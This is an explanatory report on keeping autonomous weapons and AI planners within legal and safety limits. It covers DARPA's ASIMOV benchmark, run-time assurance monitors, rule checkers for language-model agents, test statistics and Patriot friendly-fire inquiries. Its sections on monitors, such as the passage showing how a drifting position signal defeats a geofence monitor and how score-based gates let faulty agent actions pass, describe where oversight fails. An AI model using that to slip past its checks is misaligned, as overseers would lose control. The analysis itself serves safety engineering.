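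DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme in December 2024. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". According to The New Republic, DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. The programme's web page, *ASIMOV*, still listed no results in January 2026.

In May 2026, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) published *REBAR*, the most substantial public result so far, which describes a benchmark and a trial of it on a simulated drone. They credit DARPA's funding without naming ASIMOV. However, nearly all their employers belong to the team that the software company Kitware (2024) assembled for its $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, so REBAR is very probably a product of the programme.

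REBAR breaks the five principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 kinds of behaviour, then 135 observables, which are things a simulation can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. The drone had to find and report targets such as a mobile radar. The researchers simulated 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the surroundings concealed things, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

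The drone classified civilians and enemies well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in scenes that the benchmark rated as easy. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. The conditions they list for engaging a target cover certainty of detection, views from several angles and consistent labels, but not bystanders. The problem therefore seems to be more that the drone lacked a rule about bystanders than that an existing rule failed. The benchmark was still useful, because the drone's high mission score would have hidden this gap.

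Two features of the scoring could mislead a buyer. REBAR rates the difficulty of a scene by its easiest factor, so dense fog with no rain counts as easy. This avoids giving a drone too much credit for a success, but some failures in "easy" scenes may have happened in hard ones. The main score also leaves out failed tests. In the researchers' worked example, an agent that passes three tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50, although a separate "confidence" figure, the share of tests passed, falls from 100% to about 67%.

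The benchmark also leaves out anything a simulation cannot measure, including whether a hardware kill switch works and whether the machine can withstand physical tampering.

### Can software weigh civilian deaths?

The longest dispute about the governor concerns proportionality, the ban on excessive harm to civilians. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, says the easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least collateral damage, and the hard one is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any civilian deaths. He argues that nobody has a measure for that comparison and that a human has to judge it in each situation.

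The governor's search deals with the easy problem, at least in simulation, but its table deals with the hard one only by looking up an answer that people chose in advance. Defenders of the governor can argue that this lets commanders make the moral judgement without the pressure of battle and lets the robot apply it consistently. The drawback is that military advantage can change within minutes. A convoy rated at level 2 in the morning may turn out to carry missiles aimed at a city, or may have lost its value because the battle it was driving towards is over. Unless someone with a radio link and time to think updates the rating during the mission, the robot will act on an old one.

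Work by the University of New South Wales, one of the ASIMOV contractors, shows how much would depend on such choices even if the measurement problem were solved. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that engineers already have acceptable scores for proportionality and for "force protection", their stand-in for military advantage. They then ask how much weight software should give each score when it ranks situations in which an autonomous weapon might be used.

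Their made-up example has two scenarios. The first scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. If force protection has weight *w* and proportionality has the rest, the first scenario comes out ahead when

15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*),

which is true whenever *w* is above 6/13, or about 46%. Two of their three methods put the weight at 54% and 50%, so the weapon looks better suited to the first scenario. The third method, which takes in an expert's expectations, gives force protection only 7% and reverses the ranking.

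Proportionality received the remaining 93% because the expert's figures differed from the simulated ones more for proportionality than for force protection, not because the expert said it deserved that weight. Akay and colleagues also reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less, because they do not help to tell the scenarios apart. This makes sense for ranking options, but if every available attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, the law forbids all of them, including the one ranked best.

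Sharkey's objection is therefore strongest against a robot that makes the whole proportionality judgement itself, and weaker against software that can only block attacks. A rule blocking any attack expected to harm a civilian, for example, would be stricter than the law and much easier to write, although it would still rely on the robot's ability to detect civilians.

### Might a robot do better than a soldier?

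Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot could outperform a human soldier in one respect, because it does not need to defend itself. Soldiers who kill civilians often say they feared for their own lives. A robot can wait until it is sure of its target, even if waiting means the enemy destroys it.

This claim holds, they say, only if the robot values civilian lives above its own survival. They admit that nothing guarantees anyone will build it that way, and an army that has paid for the robot has a reason not to. They also allow the robot to defend soldiers under attack. The advantage shrinks in that case, because a delay puts soldiers' lives at risk rather than a machine.

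The claim also depends on the whole project's assumption about perception. The governor holds fire when the robot's certainty is low, but this doesn't protect civilians when the robot is confident and wrong. A robot without fear can still mistake a farmer's excavator for an armoured carrier, as a frightened soldier can, and every other robot running the same software may repeat the mistake.

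## How can a simple monitor keep a learned controller within bounds?

A robot can measure its own position and speed far more reliably than it can tell an excavator from an armoured carrier. Run-time assurance takes advantage of this by letting a separate monitor overrule the main software, or complex controller, which can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. To enforce a boundary, the monitor needs only the position and speed of the robot and a reliable figure for how quickly it can stop.

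### A switch and a back-up

A complex controller drives or flies the machine in normal use. A monitor compares measurements with a limit, and a switching rule determines whether the motors are controlled by the complex controller or by a back-up that does something simple, such as braking to a halt. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 publication and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and they still have to work out a new switching rule for each use.

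Suppose the patrol robot's monitor runs ten times a second. Each time, it calculates whether the robot could still brake before the river even if the neural network sent the worst possible command for the next tenth of a second. If the robot could, the monitor lets the network's command through, good or bad. If not, the back-up stops the robot. As long as the robot starts where it can stop in time, it will therefore always be able to stop in time. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switching rule and the back-up work, but they do not have to prove anything about the network.

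Safety then depends entirely on those three parts. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the industry standard for run-time assurance, write that the parts need the same level of assurance the complex controller would have needed alone. If a neural network's mistake could destroy an aircraft, the monitor has to meet the strictest requirements for aviation software. The approach is still worthwhile because a braking rule, unlike a neural network, is short enough to check line by line.

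### Stopping before the river

The central calculation for a geofence takes one line. The robot drives straight towards the boundary at speed *v*. Its reaction time *t* runs from the moment the monitor detects the problem until the brakes take hold, *a* is the rate at which the brakes slow the robot, and *e* is the largest error expected in its position. The robot covers *vt* before it starts to brake and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so its measured distance *d* from the boundary has to satisfy

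*d* > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*.

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s, braking at 4 m/s² and a position error of up to 5 m, the robot needs 5 + 12.5 + 5 = 22.5 m. At 20 m/s it needs 65 m, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m reliably clear, the monitor should block or change the movement, however confident the neural network is.

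The trigger distance is correct only if the numbers used to calculate it are. If the patrol robot drives onto ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s², it will travel 5 m before braking and another 50 m before it stops. If the monitor triggers 22.5 m from the boundary, the robot will stop 32.5 m past it, even with a perfect position signal.

### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a standard for unmanned aircraft. F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), separates the limit from a trigger threshold inside it. For the patrol robot, the limit is the river bank and the threshold is the line 22.5 m before it. When the robot crosses the threshold, the back-up (a "recovery function" in the standard) takes over. The back-up may then return control to the complex controller, or keep control for as long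 as that controller misbehaves. If the robot crosses the limit, the run-time assurance system has failed.

ASTM also deals with the problem of ice. Designers have to work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where a recovery function can keep the machine safe. The system's coverage is the overlap,

*D*ᴿᵀᴬ = *D*ᴹ ∩ *D*ᴿᶠ,

where *D*ᴹ is the set of conditions that the monitors handle, *D*ᴿᶠ is the set that the recovery functions handle, and *D*ᴿᵀᴬ contains the conditions in both. Designers must ensure that nobody relies on the system outside this overlap. The army could keep the patrol robot off icy ground, or limit it there to about 5.4 m/s, the speed from which it can still stop within the same 22.5 m.

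A threshold set too far from the limit causes false alarms, and soldiers may resent a robot that keeps braking for no visible reason. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches repeatedly between the two controllers. The patrol robot could avoid chattering by returning control to the network only once it is 30 m from the river. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex controller. A robot whose network constantly steers it toward the river would stay on the right side but never complete a patrol.

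A simple monitor appeals to manufacturers partly because they can upgrade the complex controller after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This matters for a military robot because engineers may want to retrain its network every few weeks, while the monitor's braking rule can stay the same for years.

### A position signal that is 30 metres out

Now suppose that a shift in the position signal makes the patrol robot appear 30 m farther from the river than it is. The monitor triggers the brakes when the measured distance to the boundary falls to 22.5 m, but by then the robot is already 7.5 m beyond it. The robot needs another 17.5 m to react and brake, so it stops 25 m outside. According to its own data, it has stopped 5 m inside, so the monitor records no violation.

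Every part has worked as designed. Treating an unknown position as forbidden ground does not help, because the robot has an estimate of its position and the estimate is wrong. This is what Or calls a silent failure, in which the machine keeps operating normally, with high confidence, while its data about the world are false.

Designers could raise the allowance *e* from 5 m to 30 m. The robot would then have to start braking 47.5 m from the river, and the army would lose a 25-metre strip of ground along the whole bank. Even the larger allowance would not cover a shift of 60 m.

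A better defence is to compare sensors. ASTM's design includes an "input manager", which checks data before the monitor uses them. It rejects impossible values and tests whether independent measurements agree. If the satellite position jumps 30 m in one second while the wheels have turned only far enough for 10 m, something is wrong. A slow drift is harder to catch, because an error growing at 5 cm per second looks like ordinary noise from one second to the next but reaches 30 m in ten minutes. Comparing the satellite and wheel measurements over a longer period helps until wheel slip produces errors of similar size.

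### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch takes all control away from the complex controller at once. Other filters correct its commands gradually, and many of these use a control barrier function. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) is a tutorial on both approaches.

Let *x* be the machine's state, meaning the measurements that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. The barrier function *h*(*x*) turns the state into a single number that is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

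d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* would change under the command (*t* is now time). The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. This means *h* can fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at the edge, so it never becomes negative.

For the patrol robot, let *h* be the distance *d* to the boundary and let α(*h*) be *c* × *h*, where *c* is a constant that the engineers choose. As the robot drives towards the boundary at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at that speed, so d*h*/d*t* is −*v* and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *cd*. With *c* at 0.4 per second, the robot may approach at up to 10 m/s when it is 25 m from the boundary, 4 m/s at 10 m, and 0 m/s at the boundary.

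This simple version leaves out reaction time and position error. It can also require more braking than the robot can deliver. With *c* at 0.4 per second, a robot at 10 m/s has to slow at *cv*, or 4 m/s², to stay under the cap, which is exactly what its brakes can do. If the engineers set *c* to 0.5 per second instead, the robot may keep up its speed until it is 20 m from the river, but it would then have to slow at 5 m/s². The hard part of designing a barrier function is therefore to keep it within the machine's physical limits.

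### Evidence from aircraft

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is an established use of the idea, with a human pilot as the complex controller. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), and hard manoeuvres can disorient a pilot or cause unconsciousness. The system monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Run-time assurance suits this problem unusually well because the system can calculate the danger from the terrain and the flight path, and climbing away is nearly always safe.

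Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out autonomy software. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began its back-up manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, at that moment. From the simulated path it calculates a margin *m*, which is positive if the aircraft would stay inside every limit and complete the turn. It then sends the aircraft a mixture of commands:

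(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × back-up command, with λ = e^(−β*m*).

The back-up's share of control, λ, runs from 0 to 1. In this formula, e is about 2.718 and β is a positive number that sets how early the filter intervenes. If β is 1, the back-up has about 5% of control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero. The filter simulates a manoeuvre that the aircraft can perform, so it avoids ordering an impossible one as long as the simulation is accurate.

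The team flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024, with pilots who deliberately tried to break the limits. The altitude limits and the geofences held every time. In one test, a pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. In another, the pilot rolled hard towards a geofence for about 25 seconds while Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to it.

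The limit on acceleration held less exactly. The pilots felt fractions of a g more than the permitted 4 g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than predicted by the simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when pilots pushed against the altitude limits, and Guardrails sometimes intervened well before it needed to. The team counted all 14 test points as successes. Even if the tests were independent and typical of real flying, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, at 95% confidence.

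Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight companies built software for simulated dogfights, and in 2020 the winning agent beat an expert human pilot. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), DARPA's contractors later loaded an agent onto the X-62A, and it controlled the aircraft in several flights against simulated opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, describes a team that trained a new kind of neural network and flew it live within six months.

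In the Guardrails flights, however, the filter supervised a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related filter with a learned controller, but in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the hazards in a plan to fly a neural-network wingman with run-time assurance. The plan kept a human safety pilot on board who could take over at any time, and it confined the flights to clear weather and a fixed altitude band.

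The US Air Force plans to fly more than a thousand uncrewed jets as collaborative combat aircraft, without safety pilots on board. A manufacturer could put the software that keeps such an aircraft from hitting the ground or leaving its airspace into a separate, certified monitor, and let the Air Force update the mission software freely. But that monitor would not restrict which targets the aircraft chose, so it could obey every flight limit and still attack a school bus.

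Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, protected a mobile ground robot whose controller had learned by imitating examples. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The learned controller could act freely only in states from which engineers had certified that a back-up controller could recover, so a weak back-up would have limited what the robot could do. Jäger and colleagues enlarged this set of states by giving the robot several back-ups and selecting among them as conditions changed.

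### Rules for language-model planners

Language models pose a different problem because they produce plans in words, which give a monitor no speed or braking distance to check. Armed forces are already buying them for planning. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

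A language model acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "move robot 3 to this grid square". Engineers can add a checker that inspects each call before it runs. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a triggering event, a condition, and an action to enforce. For the patrol robot, a request to fire could trigger a rule that blocks the request if no operator has approved the target in the past minute. The checker tests only that condition, so the model's reasons for firing do not affect the result.

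In tests, AgentSpec's rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that ran computer code. They also prevented every traffic violation in the driving scenarios and every hazardous action in ten categories of robot task, with delays measured in milliseconds. Rules written by a language model did less well. Those by OpenAI's o1, now an old model, were usually right when they flagged an action as risky, but they caught only about 71% of risky actions. Another system, RoboGuard, checks a robot's whole plan before the robot starts. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, but that it does not monitor the robot while it carries out the plan.

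Rules can also cover the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that separate what the agent must do from what its surroundings are assumed to do. Such a contract could guarantee that, as long as the radio link works, the robot never attacks without prior approval. A buyer can then see that the guarantee does not hold if the link fails.

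Designers also have to decide how to combine several checks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares adding up risk signals into one score with using a set of gates, each of which can block an action by itself. Under a score, good results elsewhere can outweigh a missing approval. In constructed cases involving coding agents, a score-based rule with example settings let through 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. Lowering the score's threshold with hindsight could make it match the gates exactly, so the settings were as much at fault as the use of a score. When another company's model wrote new cases without seeing the rules, both methods let through 35 of 79 faulty actions, because no gate or signal covered those faults. The patrol robot has the same weakness if nobody wrote a rule about ambulances.

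Some contracts guarantee compliance only with a stated probability. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a contract has three numbers: the probability *p* that the agent complies, the deviation δ that the contract tolerates, and the number of steps *k* within which the agent has to recover. This suits a language model, which can respond differently to the same request. But even if an agent complies in 99% of missions, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent missions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Allowing time for recovery also helps only when the agent can correct its mistake, as with a badly drafted route, and is of little use for an irreversible action such as firing a rocket.

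A stronger guarantee is possible for narrow rules. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent submits a proposed proof with each tool call, and a checker runs the call only if the proof is valid. The paper proves that the agent then keeps to its contract at every instant, whatever it requests. The theorem depends on four assumptions, one of which covers every state the system can reach, including through outside events. An engineer can perhaps list those states for a database, but nobody can list them for a valley with farmers, fog and an enemy in it.

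Richard and colleagues recommend such checks for the outer limits of a mission, such as which types of action need prior authorisation. A goal like "protect the depot" is too vague to prove anything about. The checks can therefore confine a language-model planner to an area, a time and a list of permitted actions, but its decisions within those limits remain unproven.

### No instrument measures civilian status

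Like the ethical governor, a run-time monitor depends on other software to describe the scene when its limit concerns people. Radar can measure a person's distance and speed, but whether the law protects that person depends on who they are and what they are doing, for example whether a man with a shovel is digging a ditch or burying a mine.

A monitor for a rule against attacking civilians would have to get the label "civilian" from an image classifier. This would put an unverified network back into the part of the system that engineers were supposed to verify. ASTM's standard forbids monitors to use unchecked data directly, but an input manager can only test whether data are plausible and consistent. It could accept "armoured carrier, 0.93" when the object is an excavator. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*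 that better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty in open surroundings. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, but this helps only when the software can detect the failure.

Designers can replace "civilian" with something easier to detect. For instance, the monitor could block any attack when a heat sensor detects a warm, human-sized object within 50 m of the target. That rule would protect the farmer in his excavator if the sensor could detect him through the cab. It would also protect enemy infantry walking beside their tanks, and an enemy who learned of the rule could block attacks by always keeping someone near each tank.

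The method also needs a safe fallback, which weapons do not always have. The patrol robot can usually hold its fire and stop, although stopping may be wrong if soldiers beside it are under attack. A missile in flight cannot stop, so its fallback needs empty ground within reach. A ship's defensive gun has seconds to deal with a fast object that may be a missile or a friendly jet. Neither firing nor holding fire is a safe fallback, because the wrong choice may kill the jet's pilot or the ship's crew. ASTM advises against operating where there is a gap in coverage, but a navy cannot follow that advice when the object is already approaching.

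## What do tests and accidents show about whether limits hold?

Suppose testers drive the patrol robot toward its geofence 300 times, and it stops in time on every run. The robot may still have a rare fault that those runs didn't trigger, but the results put an upper bound on how often it fails.

If the robot fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a bound with 95% confidence, testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

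(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, because a robot that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300. A robot that failed once in 200 runs would have a 22% chance, so the testers cannot rule out that rate. If an army's robots approach the river 1,000 times a year, they could still cross it up to about ten times, even with the clean test record.

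Establishing a bound of one in a million, the figure in the American fuze standard, would take about three million runs without a failure. At one run every ten minutes, day and night, that is 57 years of testing. If the robot fails once in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Engineers who then repair the fault have to start counting again, because they have changed the robot.

### When 300 runs count as ten

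The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers make 30 runs a night for ten nights, and the robot's position error depends mainly on that night's satellite reception. Each night's runs will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the testers have ten independent trials instead of 300, and having no failures supports an upper bound of only about 26% on the failure rate.

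The trials also have to resemble real use. If 5% of patrols take place on ice, and the robot always slides over the boundary on ice, it will cross on one patrol in every 20, but no number of tests on dry ground will reveal the problem. An enemy makes this worse by looking for conditions that the testers left out. Hall warns that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how an autonomous weapon will perform against an opponent who adapts.

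Learned components are especially hard to test by sampling. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot describes an image classifier that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not when they were tilted or overturned. Vehicles are much more likely to be in such positions on a battlefield than on a road. The article adds that engineers did not know how to test such software for errors in advance.

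Seven years later, Richard and colleagues still describe the testing of advanced AI models as incomplete, because developers cannot interpret a model's internal workings and have to judge it by its responses to chosen inputs. In July 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes. These incidents involved cyber capabilities, not weapons, but Richard and colleagues see them as symptoms of testing that is still largely ad hoc.

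A test record also applies only to the version of the machine that was tested, and some machines change without being retrained. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent that stores memories can change from one week to the next without any declared update. They recommend deciding in advance when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### What simulation can add

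A computer can simulate three million approaches to the river, with ice, fog and false satellite signals, without wear on a real vehicle. Hall recommends investing in simulation and experiments because autonomous weapons may face fast, confusing situations that are hard to stage.

Simulation results depend on the simulated world. If every surface in it has the grip of dry gravel, three million runs without a breach will not show whether the limits hold on ice. Testers therefore have to repeat some of the simulated runs with the real machine and compare the results. The small breaches of the acceleration limit in the Guardrails flights occurred because the model differed from the real aircraft.

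Simulation is most useful for finding dangerous conditions, so that testers can concentrate real trials on them. Suppose simulation shows that the patrol robot is at risk only when its satellite position suddenly jumps, and suppose this happens on 1 patrol in 1,000. Testers can feed the real robot 300 false jumps. If it stops in time on every run, it fails in fewer than about 1% of jumps, so jumps cause a crossing on fewer than about 1 patrol in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 ordinary patrols without a crossing to support the same bound. Testing only the jumps works if the testers know how common jumps are, the false jumps resemble real ones, and the simulation has not missed another danger.

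### Ten false targets

Tests of target recognition have to include many harmless objects, because a weapon usually meets far more of them than targets. Suppose a sensor wrongly identifies 1 harmless object in 1,000 as a target. If it scans 10,000 harmless objects during a campaign, it will produce about ten false targets. The chance that it produces none is about 1 in 22,000.

If the area also contains ten enemy vehicles and the sensor finds nine of them, it reports 19 targets, ten of them harmless. A buyer told that the sensor correctly rejects 99.9% of harmless objects might not expect more than half of its reported targets to be false.

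A second sensor with the same error rate would cut the expected number of false targets from ten to 0.01 if the two sensors fail independently. If the same camouflage net or radio interference causes errors in both, the number could stay near ten.

An operator can also act as the second check. An operator who catches 90% of false targets would let through an average of one in ten, while an operator who approves everything would let them all through.

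### A bomb that obeyed its coordinates

Accidents reveal problems that a test of the machine alone would miss. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. According to Technology and Society, the intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards from the coordinates the Central Intelligence Agency had provided. Faulty maps contributed to the error, and reviewers failed to catch it.

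This bomb would have passed a guidance test because it hit the coordinates it was given. A geofence likewise enforces whatever boundary the crew enters.

### A jet that matched a missile's profile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries had to distinguish enemy missiles from friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths. But they also shot down two friendly jets, killing three people.

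Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000. To show before the war, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below that level, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights near Patriot batteries without a mistaken attack, more than the coalition flew in the whole war.

The first loss came on the night of 22 March, as an RAF Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmitters. Their screen showed it coming straight at them, and they got no answer to an electronic identification query. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

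The classification rule should have excluded the Tornado. Its programmers based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification check should also have protected the aircraft. A reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military code, would have prevented the attack. But the Tornado's transponder, the radio that answers identification queries, had a fault. The board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some power failures gave the crew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them might not have saved this jet, because a transponder without power could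 not reply in either mode.

Patriot's software counted a missing transponder reply as evidence that the target was a missile. This rule protects a battery against real missiles, which have no transponders, but it endangers friendly aircraft whose transponders fail. The patrol robot responds to missing information in the opposite way, by holding fire when it loses its position fix.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the jet when its path changed.

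US and British investigators emphasised different causes. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had repeated a claim that the Tornado failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, but that the people who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

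### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that nobody could fire before someone had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this limit failed 11 days later, in a second shootdown. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of the human errors behind both shootdowns.

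Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare for an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once a launcher was ready. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, its seeker switched on and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

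Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), includes a deliberate order to fire, which Hawley's leaves out. In this account, a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to an air-defence command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

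If Hawley is right, the standby limit held until an officer removed it without realising what would follow. In that case, requiring a separate command to fire would have preserved the chance for a second check. If Central Command is right, the problem was mistaking two detections for independent confirmation, when both came from Patriot batteries with similar equipment and the reports reinforced one another.

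The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists later improvements, including satellite radio links to headquarters and software that classified aircraft and missiles better.

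Ships face the same problem. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic, so treating it as the failure of a single limit would be wrong.

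### Crews who trusted the machine

Training can push operators towards approving a machine's choices without checking them. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats and covered too little on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators learned to trust the software, which ran largely automatically. It judged this suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

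Boredom is part of the difficulty. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at watching an automatic system for long periods and then suddenly taking over. They have less practice than someone who controls the weapon directly, and they must first work out what is happening. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

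Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, after the first war with Iraq. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to confuse with the enemy. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed the Army's mind. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

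Hawley's account is partly a personal history by someone whose warnings the Army ignored, but the two official inquiries support his main point about training. The inquiries do not prove that over-trust alone caused either death. A more sceptical crew would still have had one minute to decide, with a poor radio connection and a symbol on the screen showing an incoming missile.

Too little trust in automation can also be dangerous, because operators who check every target lose the speed that automatic mode provides. People also misidentify targets without automation. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Technology and Society, one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

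The Army has since trained Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and exposed them to situations like those of 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. A scripted test can therefore make both the crew and the software look safer than they are.

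### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The gun was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, one of eight in a row, 20 metres apart. According to the defence minister's official account, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, it swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in less than a second.

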